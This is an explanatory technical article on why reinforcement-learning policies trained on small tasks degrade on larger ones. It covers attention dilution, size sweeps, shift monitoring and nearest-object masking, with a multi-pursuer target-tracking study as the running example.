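# Running reinforcement-learning policies on tasks larger than those they were trained on

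## Why a policy trained on small tasks can fail on larger ones

Training a reinforcement-learning policy on a large task, such as controlling a robot, planning delivery routes or scheduling jobs on a computer cluster, takes a lot of computation and sometimes fails outright. Researchers therefore commonly train the policy on a small version of the task and run it on a larger one. Its performance then often drops, mainly because the inputs from the larger task no longer resemble those it was trained on.

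A target-tracking problem illustrates the difficulty. In *Scalable Reinforcement Learning Policies for Multi-Agent Control*, Hsu, Jeong and colleagues (2020) trained simulated pursuers to track moving targets, with at most four pursuers and four targets. They then ran the trained policies with up to 1,000 pursuers and 1,000 targets.

### Policies, observations and zero-shot use

The standard formal model of a task is the Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a rule for the probability of each next state, and a distribution of starting states. The policy is the learned rule that turns what the agent observes into an action or a probability for each action. It is usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The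 return is the sum of the rewards, usually with later ones discounted, as in $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ with $\gamma$ a little below 1. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. For example, a pursuer picks one of twelve combinations of speed and turning rate at every step, and its reward rises as the uncertainty about the targets' positions, averaged over all targets, falls.

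An agent seldom has access to the full state. It receives an observation, and a task is partially observable if the observation leaves out part of the state. A pursuer's sensor detects targets only within a cone that extends 10 metres. The policy's input still grows with the number of targets, because a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating positions from noisy measurements, maintains an estimate for every target, and every pursuer can read all the estimates. The policy receives six numbers per target: the estimated distance and bearing, the rate at which each is changing, the size of the uncertainty, and whether the target is in sensor range. That is 24 numbers for four targets and 6,000 for 1,000.

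Zero-shot use means running a policy on a new task without further training. *A Novel Switch-Type Policy Network for Resource Allocation Problems* (2025) contrasts it with few-shot use, which adds a round of fine-tuning on the new tasks. In *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025) point out that work on generalisation often leaves it unclear whether a result is zero-shot or came after fine-tuning or full retraining. They also list a fixed number of agents among the assumptions that many algorithms rely on.

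The task space is the set of tasks that a policy may face. The training size is the largest number of objects, map size and task length that occurred in training. On tasks beyond the training size, a policy can face distribution shift, which is a difference between the inputs it receives in use and those it received in training. It can also show a generalisation gap, which Kirk and colleagues define as the expected return on the training tasks minus the expected return on the test tasks. Distribution shift can occur without harming performance if the policy's output does not depend on the part of the input that changed.

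### Four ways in which a task can grow

A larger task may put more objects into the input, involve greater distances or coordinates, or take more steps to complete. Its density, the number of agents or objects per unit of area, may also be different.

The number of objects equals their density times the area of the map, so changing one of these means changing at least one other. The task can get longer, however, without anything else changing.

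| Change to the task | Objects in the input | Greatest distance | Density | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets instead of 4, map enlarged in proportion | ×250 | ×16 | same | same |
| 1,000 targets instead of 4, original map | ×250 | same | ×250 | same |
| 4 targets, enlarged map | same | ×16 | ÷250 | same |
| 4 targets, original map, longer episode | same | same | same | more |
| Delivery route with 1,000 stops instead of 100, same area | ×10 | same | ×10 | about ×10 |

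Hsu and colleagues enlarged the map in proportion to the number of pursuers. The original map covered 2,500 square metres, or 50 metres by 50 if it was square. At the same density, 1,000 pursuers need 625,000 square metres, or about 790 metres by 790. The greatest possible distance to a target rises from 71 metres to about 1,120, far beyond any distance in the training data, but a pursuer's immediate surroundings hardly change. Its sensor covers about 79 square metres, so if targets are evenly spread, an average of 0.13 would be in range on either map. If all 1,000 targets were on the original map, the average would be 31. A policy whose input stopped at a fixed distance would therefore receive much the same input on the enlarged map as in training, but very different input on the original map with 1,000 targets.

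Larger routing problems usually have more stops in the same area. In *Distance-aware Attention Reshaping*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) place all the stops of a delivery problem in a square of side 1. Going from 100 stops to 1,000 keeps every coordinate in the same range but makes the stops ten times as dense. The task also takes more steps, because the policy picks one stop per step.

A larger task can also take longer because agents have farther to travel. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (2025) enlarged the world as it added agents, and extended the test episodes to 200 steps because each agent needed longer to reach its goal. A longer task gives a policy more chances to make a mistake. A policy that makes an unrecoverable mistake once in 500 steps on average has a 67% chance of completing 200 steps without one, but only a 2% chance of completing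 2,000. The policy in the 2025 study, trained with three agents, still succeeded in more than 90% of cases with 96 agents.

### Why some networks cannot take a larger input at all

The simplest neural network for the pursuer would be a multilayer perceptron, a stack of layers that each multiply their input by a table of learned weights. The first layer computes

$$h = \sigma(Wx + b),$$

where $x$ is the observation, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. With four targets $x$ has 24 entries and $W$ has 24 columns. For an $x$ with 6,000 entries the product $Wx$ does not exist. Hsu and colleagues needed a separate perceptron for each number of targets from one to four.

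Reserving 1,000 slots in advance and filling the unused ones with zeros would let the network run, but it would not have learned anything about the extra slots. The training update for a first-layer weight is proportional to the weight's input, so a weight whose input was always zero keeps its random starting value or, under some training methods, decays towards zero. A perceptron also has different weights for each slot, so it has to learn from examples that swapping two targets changes nothing. The number of possible orders grows quickly, from 24 for four targets to more than 3.6 million for ten.

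The output can impose the same limit. A scheduler with one output for each of 16 servers cannot choose a seventeenth, and *SCALE* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier schedulers based on reinforcement learning had this defect. The pursuer's twelve actions do not depend on the number of targets, so only its input is a problem. Fixed sizes remain common. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) compared policies trained with four agents on teams of two to eight, but could include five well-known multi-agent methods only for teams of four.

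### Designs that accept any number of objects

With parameter sharing, all pursuers use one set of learned weights $\theta$, so adding pursuers requires no new weights. Pursuer $i$ draws its action from $\pi_\theta(a \mid o_i)$, where $o_i$ is its own observation. In each pursuer's observation, Hsu and colleagues express target positions relative to that pursuer, which keeps the inputs comparable across pursuers.

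The number of objects needs a second step. A set encoder applies one shared function $\psi$ to each object, which turns the object's features into a vector of fixed length, its embedding. It then adds the embeddings and passes the total to another function $\rho$:

$$f(s_1,\dots,s_M) = \rho\!\left(\sum_{j=1}^{M} \psi(s_j)\right).$$

Here $s_j$ holds the six numbers for target $j$, and $\psi$ and $\rho$ are learned. The sum has the same length for any $M$ and does not depend on the order of the targets. A mean or a maximum can replace the sum. *Size Independent Neural Transfer for RDDL Planning* (Garg, Bajpai and Mausam, 2021) uses the maximum and solves the output problem similarly, with one shared function that turns each object's embedding into action probabilities.

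Attention replaces the plain sum by a weighted one. The network computes a query vector $q$, which stands for what the decision requires, and for each object a key $u_j$ and a value $v_j$. Then

$$e_j = \frac{q \cdot u_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp(e_l)}, \qquad y = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\alpha_j v_j .$$

The score $e_j$ measures how well object $j$ matches the query, and $d$ is the length of the vectors. The middle formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and $y$ is the output. The formulas work for any $M$. Hsu and colleagues combined attention with a set encoder, so their policy can run with 1,000 targets after training with four.

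A policy's ability to run on a larger task is little evidence of how well it will perform. When it received every target, one policy did worse as tasks grew past the training size. The formulas show two ways this can happen.

### What a sum, a mean and a maximum do as objects are added

Suppose that one entry of the embedding averages 0.5 over the targets. The sum is about 2 with four targets and about 500 with 1,000. During training, the function $\rho$ received only the small totals that one to four targets produce, so it has to extrapolate at 500. Some types of network unit extrapolate linearly and others saturate, but training didn't fit either type at such values, so the output can't be relied on.

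A mean stays at 0.5 as the number of targets grows, but each target's weight in it shrinks. One urgent target has a weight of a quarter among four targets and a thousandth among 1,000. The number of targets also cannot be determined from the mean alone. A maximum is less sensitive to the number of targets, but it still tends to rise as targets are added. The largest of four draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.0, while the largest of 1,000 averages 3.2.

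In *On Transferring Transferability*, Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025) passed sets of growing size, with points drawn from a normal distribution, through untrained networks that combined the elements by sum, mean or maximum. The outputs diverged with the sum and the maximum. With the mean, they approached a limit, with an error that shrank as one over the square root of the set's size. The best choice still depends on the task. When the researchers trained networks to estimate a property of the population behind the points, the mean carried over best to larger sets, but the maximum did best when the task was to find the greatest distance of any point from the origin. The sum suits cases in which the added elements embed to zero and so contribute nothing.

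The pursuer falls between these cases. Its reward is an average over all targets, but its best next move probably depends on the few it can reach soon.

### How attention spreads out

Take one object whose score is 2 above the scores of all the others, which are equal. Among $M$ objects its weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + (M-1)} .$$

With four objects, the relevant object's weight is 7.39/10.39, or 0.71, so the output is mostly that object's value. With 1,000 objects, the weight falls to 7.39/1,006.39, or 0.007. The object's relevance and score haven't changed, but more than 99% of the output now comes from the other objects. To restore the weight to 0.71, the object's lead in score over the others would have to grow from 2 to 7.8.

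Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that this is unavoidable whenever the scores stay within fixed bounds. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most $\delta$, every weight among $n$ objects satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta} \;\le\; \alpha_j \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}e^{\delta},$$

so that all weights shrink in proportion to $1/n$. They also trained a small attention network to pick out the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time at 16 items, 89.7% at 128, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384. The decline is gradual, and doubling the training size cost almost nothing (97.1% at 32).

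Spreading attention weights across many objects does harm only when the answer depends on a few of them. Veličković and colleagues call functions that depend on a few objects sharp, and the maximum is an example. Averaging depends on every object, so an attention layer that has to compute an average is not harmed when its weights even out.

One remedy is to magnify the differences between scores as the input grows by lowering the softmax temperature, a number that divides all the scores. Veličković and colleagues adjusted the temperature according to how spread out the weights already were, but this raised accuracy at 1,024 items only from 53.8% to 57.7%. Scalable Softmax instead multiplies the scores by $s \log n$, where the network learns $s$ separately for each attention unit. *TabICLv2* (2026) cites theoretical work that finds logarithmic scaling necessary to keep attention sharp.

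The right strength for the correction is less settled. Earlier rules multiply the scores by $\log n$ raised to the power ½, 1 or 2. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that none of these rules holds in general, because the right power depends on how many competitors have scores close to the best one. In the paper's tests, one language model running beyond its training length did best with a power between 2 and 2.5, while the temperatures another model learned fitted a power of 0.4 to 0.5. The choice makes a large difference in the example above, where the leading object's weight was 0.71 in training. If the correction is set to 1 at four objects, that weight among 1,000 objects is 0.08 with the power ½, which leaves attention far too spread out, and 0.96 with the power 1, which makes attention sharper than it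 was in training.

A different fix is to replace the softmax itself. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) studies entmax, an alternative that can give low-scoring items a weight of exactly zero. The paper compares the two by entropy, a measure of spread that reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when all $n$ weights are equal. In the example, the softmax's entropy rises from 66% of the maximum with four objects to 99.9% with 1,000. With entmax, the entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of items with nonzero weight, however many other items there are. *SharpDraft* (2026), reviewing work on language models, notes that additional items can push the entropy outside the range that occurred in training. Later layers then receive blends of objects that did not occur in training, which is a distribution shift inside the network.

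### Evidence from trained policies

Most work on softmax concerns language models or artificial problems, but the same difficulty occurs in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues examined a routing policy trained on 100 stops and found that with 1,000 stops, a great many received high scores. They attribute this partly to density. A stop that the policy would have preferred now has close neighbours with nearly the same features, so they score nearly as high. Sharpening the softmax helps little here because there is hardly any difference between the scores to magnify. They also suggest that some stops have positions or demands unlike any in training, which makes their scores unpredictable.

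*STAIRS-Former* (2026) gives another reason to doubt sharpening. In policies for teams of game units, the baseline methods spread their attention almost evenly. Strong sharpening moved nearly all of it to a single input, the summary of past steps, regardless of the situation. Very low temperatures reduced the win rate.

Xu and colleagues trained a scheduler on 16 servers and ran it on 32 and 48. Its attention layer accepts any number of servers, but the statistics of the layer's output drifted as the number of servers grew. Adding a training penalty that held those statistics steady cut the average response time at 48 servers by 8.9%. The gain is modest for only three times the training size, and the result does not show how much of the performance loss remained.

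Designs that accept the same inputs can differ widely in how well they handle larger tasks. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, an attention-based method stayed close to the best possible result on teams of two to eight, while a graph-based method and a physics-based one did poorly at sizes other than four and got worse as the team grew. Some decline was expected because penalties add up with more agents. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested agents trained with three objects on tasks with six and eight. Its own method, which represents objects separately, consistently did better than two widely used general-purpose methods. Neither test went beyond three times the training size, far below the pursuer's factor of 250.

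More training data on small tasks may not close the gap. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization*, asked how many examples of one size a learner needs to be accurate at every larger size. They describe the rule to be learned as a combination of patterns, from properties of single objects up to interactions among many. If the complex interactions fade slowly in importance, the error at the training size falls as a power of the number of examples $n$, but the error across sizes falls only as a power of $\log n$. If both powers are 1, halving the error at the training size takes twice as many examples, but halving it across sizes takes the square of the number, so a learner with a thousand examples would need a million. If the complex interactions fade fast enough, this extra need for data disappears. The theorem covers prediction from fixed data and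 assumes that exactly the same rule is correct at every size. That assumption may not hold for a pursuer, because the best behaviour among 1,000 targets may differ from the best behaviour among four.

### Removing objects from the input

All of these difficulties ease if the right action depends on only a few objects and the network receives only those. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) calls a policy sparse-dependent when the next action usually requires far fewer variables than the state contains, and trains a network to mask out the unnecessary ones. A simpler, hand-written rule can also select the objects, for example by keeping only the four nearest targets.

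An observation mask of this kind removes part of the observation before it reaches the policy, without changing which actions are permitted. An action mask restricts the actions, not the observation. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a form that multiplies each action's term in the softmax by 1 if the action is valid and by 0 if it is not, so invalid actions have zero probability.

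## Measuring the shift and testing a policy as the task grows

A policy may do badly on a large task because the inputs are unfamiliar or because the task is harder, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Separating these causes requires recording the inputs at both the training size and the larger size, and testing the policy as the task grows in controlled steps.

### Recording and comparing the inputs

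The first log comes from training, preferably near the end. Early in training, a policy reaches many situations through mistakes it later stops making, so early logs make the range of familiar inputs look wider than it is.

At every step, the log should record the step number, the number of objects in the input, the distances to each object and to the nearest one, and the number of objects within a fixed radius (a measure of local density). It should also record the outputs of a few internal layers, such as the combined vector from a set encoder and the entropy of the attention weights. If the software rescales the inputs, the log should record the rescaled values, because the network receives those. The same policy, with its weights frozen, then runs on larger tasks to produce a second log.

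The simplest comparison uses quantiles: find the range that holds the middle 99% of the training values, then count how many values from the larger task fall outside it. A two-sample test compares the whole distributions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, uses

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{train}}(x) - F_{\text{large}}(x) \right|,$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of logged values that are at most $x$. $D$ is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they do not overlap.

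Suppose the target-tracking pursuers and their targets occupy random positions on a square map. On the training map, no target is more than 71 metres from a pursuer. On the map for 1,000 targets at the same density, only 2% of targets are within 71 metres of a pursuer, so $D$ for distance is about 0.98. This shift comes from the many distant targets, because the distance to the nearest target averages about 12.5 metres on both maps, ignoring edge effects.

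A kernel can compare many quantities at once and give a single measure of similarity. A common one is $\exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\ell^2)$, which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, with $\ell$ controlling how fast. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes each episode by two statistics, its mean and its kernel similarity to a summary of the training data. On standard tests of shift detection, this matched or beat more elaborate methods with about 600 times less computation.

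Such comparisons can mislead because each step in an episode depends on the one before. A log of 10,000 steps from 50 episodes therefore contains fewer than 10,000 independent observations, and a standard test that ignores this will report a significant difference far too often. Reducing each episode to one number is safer. Comparing one half of the training log with the other also shows how large $D$ gets when there is no shift.

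Inputs also drift during an episode. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight fault detectors on a simulated moon lander. It scored each detector by the probability that a reading taken during a fault ranks above a normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One detector scored 0.90 when the normal readings came from earlier in the same episode, but only 0.54 when they came from the same steps of a fault-free run, so most of its apparent success was due to the passage of time. Step 100 on a large task should therefore be compared with step 100 on a small one, and steps beyond the length of the training episodes need a separate comparison.

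Checking each quantity separately misses changes in how they relate to each other. To create one fault, Mittag and colleagues shuffled some sensors' readings over time. Each sensor's distribution stayed the same, so its quantiles would not have revealed the fault. A detector that used statistics from a short window of steps detected it almost perfectly (0.999).

### Finding which change causes the loss

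A large $D$ shows that an input changed, but the change may be harmless. To find the cause of a drop in performance, researchers have to change one quantity at a time. For every such test, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the original condition, the new condition, the one assumption that differs, the adaptation allowed and the measure of success. For instance, a test of team size might increase the number of agents from five to ten and keep the reward rule the same.

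A second check does the reverse, running the policy on the large task but restricting one input at a time to its training range, for example by capping all distances at 71 metres. If performance recovers, that input was at least part of the problem.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, provide a broader checklist. They split the probability of a single step into five factors:

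$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o \mid s)\,p(a \mid s,o)\,p(s' \mid s,a)\,p(r \mid s,a,s').$$

Here $s$ is the state, $o$ the observation, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next state and $r$ the reward. Each factor corresponds to one category of shift: the starting state, how the state produces an observation, how the trained policy runs (for example, with rounded numbers), how the world responds to actions, and the reward rule. The taxonomy also classifies shifts by whether they happen between training and use, during continued learning, or both.

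Wibowo and colleagues tested the categories separately on a 30×30 grid with ten obstacles and one goal, where the agent sees only a square window around itself. They trained agents with three standard algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, for 400 episodes, making one change after episode 250 and letting learning continue. The table gives success rates averaged over five runs, for the 50 episodes before the change and the 150 after it.

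| Category | Change after episode 250 | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | – | 95.8% | 81.3% | 73.3% |
| Starting state | Agent starts on a different side | 55.3% | 72.4% | 59.3% |
| Observation | Window contents shifted by one cell | 44.0% | 55.6% | 75.6% |
| Running of the policy | Action scores rounded | 86.7% | 82.0% | 80.7% |
| Response of the world | Obstacles move | 80.4% | 58.5% | 45.8% |
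| Reward rule | Different rewards and penalties | 74.7% | 62.6% | 67.9% |

No algorithm did best throughout. Moving obstacles harmed PPO most, while DQN nearly recovered. A combined score from 0 to 1, which rewards high performance and quick recovery, ranged from 0.386 for PPO to 0.837 for DQN under this change. PPO's success rate rose after two of the changes, but only because PPO was still improving. Over the whole run, it did worse under every change than with no change, so such a test needs an unchanged run for comparison.

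These figures are weak evidence about zero-shot use. The researchers measured the immediate effect of each change, but they used a moving average over 50 episodes, which a single failed episode can lower by at most 0.02. Their recalculation of published results is more relevant, because those policies had no chance to adapt. A PPO policy for a simulated running robot lost 84% of its return when noise was added to its observations and 34% when noise with the same standard deviation was added to its actions, although the same amount of noise may not be an equally strong change in both places.

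Enlarging a task mostly counts as changing the starting state. Wibowo and colleagues put an older study in this category, which trained agents on 5×5 mazes and tested them on 9×9 ones. The category is too coarse here because it does not separate more objects from longer distances or higher density, which a size sweep can do. None of the grid experiments enlarged the grid.

### Designing a size sweep

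A size sweep runs the same policy at several task sizes between the training size and the deployment size. Tests at only those two sizes would not show whether performance declines gradually or collapses suddenly. For the pursuer, five sizes cover the range, each about four times the previous one. One series of tests enlarges the map to keep density fixed, and another keeps the original map.

| Targets | Fixed density: side of map | Fixed density: targets within 71 m | Original map: average distance to nearest target |
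|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 m | 100% | 12.5 m |
| 16 | 100 m | 75% | 6.3 m |
| 64 | 200 m | 28% | 3.1 m |
| 256 | 400 m | 8% | 1.6 m |
| 1,000 | 791 m | 2% | 0.8 m |

(The figures again assume random positions, and the last column ignores the edges of the map.)

A policy that fails only in the series on the original map has trouble with crowding. Failure in the fixed-density series points to the number of targets or the distances. A third series, with four targets on ever larger maps, helps separate these two causes, although density falls as the map grows. The ratio of pursuers to targets should stay the same in the first two series, because a change in the ratio would be another possible cause of failure.

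Each task size needs enough test problems to give a reliable success rate. In *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) studied policies for planning problems such as stacking blocks. Earlier work had used fixed sets of competition problems, which left large gaps between sizes and had so few problems per size that the average success rate was usually 0% or 100%. Gros and colleagues instead generated random problems at each size until the confidence interval for the success rate was narrow enough. Estimating the success rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 385 episodes if the true rate is 50%, but only about 73 if it is 95%. They tested increasing sizes until several in a row fell below a minimum success rate, because a policy that does badly at one size may do better at the next. They also raised the limit on plan length with size,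 so that a policy would not fail merely because larger problems need more steps.

Training should be repeated with several random seeds, because policies from identical set-ups can differ widely on larger tasks. The evidence comes from controller synthesis, in which a program searches a system's possible states for a control strategy guaranteed to meet given requirements, and a learned policy chooses which branch to search next. Ubukata, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Exploration in Directed Controller Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning with Soft Mixture-of-Experts*, trained 60 such policies on an air-traffic problem, ten for each of six small sizes, and tested them on 225 combinations of up to 15 aircraft and 15 altitude levels. They show results for six representative policies, each of which did well only in a narrow band around its training size. Testing along only one line through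 the grid of combinations could have made any of these six look much better or worse than it was.

Baselines make the results interpretable. A simple hand-written rule, such as "go to the nearest target", isn't trained at any size, so the drop in its performance on larger tasks gives some idea of how much harder the task has become. The unmasked policy, which receives every object, shows how much a mask helps or hurts. A random rule is also worth including, because some large tasks are easy enough to solve by chance. All the policies and rules should be tested on the same tasks.

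The average return can still hide a serious failure. The pursuer's reward averages over all targets, so with 1,000 targets, a policy that tracks each one 98% of the time gets the same average as one that always tracks 980 and never finds the other 20. Even the 5th percentile over targets would miss the neglected 20, since they make up only 2% of the total. The results should therefore include the outcome for the worst-served object, the share of objects that the policy never reached and the longest time that any object went unattended.

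### Choosing a saved policy on larger instances

A training run produces many versions of a policy, and the one that does best at the training size may not do best on larger tasks. Delgado, Sánchez Sorondo and colleagues (2022) chose among versions by their performance on larger instances in *Exploration Policies for On-the-Fly Controller Synthesis*, an early study of learned search policies for controller synthesis.

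The researchers trained the policy on six problems at the smallest useful size, with the number of components and the number of states per component each set by a parameter equal to 2. The policy received a reward of −1 for every transition it added to the search, so a higher return meant a shorter search. A poor policy could slow the search but could not produce a wrong controller. The researchers saved the network every 5,000 steps and tested a sample of 100 saved versions on sizes up to 15, with a limit of 5,000 transitions. They tried a policy on a larger size only after it had solved the adjacent smaller ones. They selected the version that solved the most instances and broke ties by choosing the one that needed fewer transitions.

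The winner then had ten minutes per instance. The table shows how many of each problem's 225 instances were solved, averaged over repeated runs for the learned and random policies.

| Problem | Chosen on larger instances | Chosen at training size | Hand-written rule | Random rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic | 99.2 | 79.0 | 88 | 82.6 |
| Bidding workflow | 159.4 | 92.2 | 47 | 47.2 |
| Cat and mouse | 22.8 | 23.6 | 24 | 22.0 |
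| Dining philosophers | 89.4 | 62.4 | 137 | 46.6 |
| Travel agency | 99.2 | 100.6 | 65 | 51.8 |
| Transfer line | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225 | 60.6 |
| All | 695.0 | 582.8 | 586 | 310.8 |

The learned policies outperformed the hand-written rule overall only because they were chosen on larger instances. Without that selection, the air traffic policy did slightly worse than random search. Despite the learned policies' overall lead, the hand-written rule solved one and a half times as many instances of the dining philosophers problem. Delgado and colleagues attribute this mainly to their input features, which leave out components' index numbers so that the same features work at every size. As a result, the policy could not tell components of the same type apart.

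The result probably overstates performance somewhat, since the sizes used to choose the policy overlapped with those in the final test. *Graph Contextual Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Directed Controller Synthesis* (2025) describes a cleaner division: training on a small instance, choosing the policy on intermediate ones and deploying it on the largest.

The right size for the intermediate instances depends on the policy, because instances that every saved version solves, or that none solves, don't help choose between versions. Gros and colleagues let the size grow during the test. After each pass through the training data, they start one size above the largest training problem, try ten problems per size and continue until the success rate drops below 30%. The policy's score is the sum of the success rates. In all nine planning domains, this method picked a policy that worked on larger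 problems than those picked with fixed validation sets. Compared with the better of two fixed-set methods, it raised the largest size before performance collapsed from 37 to 67 objects in a transport problem and from 196 to 484 in a grid-visiting problem, but only from 56 to 59 in block stacking. All the candidates came from the same training runs, so the gain was due entirely to which policy was picked. However, these policies learned by imitating an optimal planner, and the larger validation problems took about eight times as long to run as a fixed set.

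Ubukata and colleagues argue that even the best single policy has weak regions, so they combine several policies, giving more weight to those that needed fewer steps on tasks of similar size and that are more confident at the start. On the air-traffic problem, the combination solved a wider range of sizes than any single policy. However, every policy in the mixture has to run at each step.

### Monitoring a policy in operation

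Some shifts are obvious before a task begins. For example, a route planner can compare its number of stops with the sizes that the sweep covered. Other shifts develop during operation, such as when robots crowd together. A monitor can check for these by using the same statistics to compute a score at every step, such as the difference between the current local density and its training average, and raising an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

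The threshold is usually set using data from normal operation. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) ran each trained policy without faults, held out 20 episodes and put the threshold for most detectors at the 95th percentile of the scores. About 5% of normal steps then raise a false alarm, or 25 in a 500-step episode. This may be acceptable if an alarm only slows a robot briefly, but not if every alarm calls a person. Instead, basing the threshold on the highest score in each normal episode limits the number of episodes with a false alarm.

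A higher threshold delays alarms for real faults. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, one detector predicted the next state and used the prediction error as its score. It was the best of the eight at ranking faulty steps above normal ones, but its threshold was the highest score in fault-free validation data, and it took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, out of a possible 334. With the 95th-percentile rule in the later study, the same kind of detector took 12.5 steps, though that study did not include the hardest faults.

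Neither rule tests whether the policy still works. If success in the size sweep fell below an acceptable level at a certain local density, that density is a better threshold than a percentile of the training data, and it avoids alarms about shifts that the policy handles well.

After an alarm, the system can slow down, switch to a simple rule or ask a person. Slowing down gives a robot more time to react but does not make its inputs more familiar, so it helps mainly when the cause will pass, as when a crowd disperses. A simple rule does not depend on the training distribution, and its performance at each size is already known from the sweep. The learned policy should resume only once the score has dropped well below the threshold, so that the system does not keep switching back and forth. Asking a person suits decisions that can wait, such as approving a delivery route. Mittag and colleagues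 list deferring and switching to a safe controller as possible responses but tested only detection, so their results do not show how much harm these responses would prevent.

Recent detectors are useful but far from reliable. The later study compared 15 of them in six simulated environments on four faults: noisy sensors, missing readings, a sudden change in the readings and a stuck actuator. The best detector ranked a faulty step above a normal one 95.8% of the time and raised an alarm after 11 steps on average, while three others took more than 100. Mittag and colleagues found that, with a threshold low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps, the best detector also flagged 12.8% of normal ones. If 1% of all steps were faulty, only about 7% of its alarms would be genuine.

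Neither study tested a growing number of objects or a larger map. The closest case is a fault in *OOD-RL-Bench* that changed the lander's dynamics gradually over 200 steps, much as density might rise during operation. The detector that ranked these steps best scored 0.87 but took 326 of the 334 available steps to raise an alarm. The fastest detector took 81 steps and scored 0.80.

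## Masking all but the nearest objects at deployment

If a policy works with four targets but not with 1,000, one remedy is to give it only four. A heuristic mask does this with a hand-written rule, such as keeping only the k nearest targets. The mask doesn't change the policy's weights, so developers can add it to a trained policy. Hsu and colleagues developed such a mask for their pursuers and compared it with using no mask and with training on larger tasks.

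### Training the pursuers

The pursuers share one central set of Kalman filters. When any pursuer's sensor detects a target, that target's filter combines the measurement with its previous estimate, and the uncertainty falls. The uncertainty grows while no pursuer detects the target. The policy's input is the filter's prediction for the next step, so the network does not have to learn to estimate positions from noisy measurements.

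The network learns an action-value function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following the policy afterwards. All pursuers use the same function, and their experience goes into the same store of training data. Estimates of this kind tend to come out too high, so Hsu and colleagues trained two networks and based each update on the lower estimate:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[Q_i(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\right].$$

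Here $y$ is the value towards which the update moves both networks, $r$ is the reward and $s'$ is the next situation. The term with $\alpha$ rewards randomness, so a pursuer draws its action at random, with higher-valued actions more likely, instead of always taking the best one. If two pursuers are near the same two targets, this raises the chance that one of them heads for the farther target.

Each training episode had one to four pursuers and one to four targets, with both numbers chosen at random. Pursuers started at random positions. Each target started at rest, 5 to 10 metres from a randomly chosen pursuer, and the filter's first estimate of its position was within 5 metres of the true one. Hsu and colleagues chose this start so that the pursuers would learn to track targets rather than search for them. Varying the number of targets also helps with masking, because the policy trains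 on inputs with one to four targets.

### The mask at one time step

With 1,000 targets and k = 4, one time step for one pursuer goes as follows.

1. The filters predict the positions of all 1,000 targets, and the software converts each position into a distance and bearing from the pursuer.
2. The mask ranks the targets by estimated distance. Suppose that the five shortest distances are 9, 17, 22, 30 and 31 metres.
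3. The mask keeps the first four targets and removes the other 996, including the one at 31 metres. The input shrinks from 6,000 numbers to 24.
4. The network computes a value for each of the twelve actions, and the pursuer draws one of them.

Each pursuer ranks the targets separately and repeats the ranking at every step. The filters for the hidden targets keep running, so a target that comes closer can enter the input with an up-to-date estimate.

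A target whose six numbers are set to zero can still affect the policy, because the row of zeros has an embedding, which adds to the sum in a set encoder and takes up weight in an attention layer. In the earlier example, one relevant target scored 2 above all the others and had an attention weight of 0.71 among four. If 996 blank rows scored the same as the other visible targets, the relevant target's weight would still be only 0.007. Setting the blank rows' scores to minus infinity before the softmax gives them a weight of exactly zero and restores the 0.71.

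A mask therefore stops attention from spreading out as the task grows. *DashAttention* (2026), a study of attention over long inputs, proves this for a softmax over the k highest-scoring items, and the same argument holds for any k items, including the k nearest. However, if the relevant target is not among the k nearest, the mask gives it zero weight.

### Results with up to 1,000 targets

Hsu and colleagues ran 50 episodes per task size for each of five random seeds, keeping the density the same as with four of each. Returns at different sizes are roughly comparable because the reward averages over targets. The table summarises the results on tasks larger than the training size.

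| Largest training task | Mask at deployment | Result on larger tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pursuers, 4 targets | None | Declined as tasks grew |
| 4 pursuers, 4 targets | k = 1 | Declined little, but did worse than with k = 4 |
| 4 pursuers, 4 targets | k = 4 | Among the best |
| 8 pursuers, 8 targets | None | Declined as tasks grew |
| 8 pursuers, 8 targets | k = 4 | Among the best |
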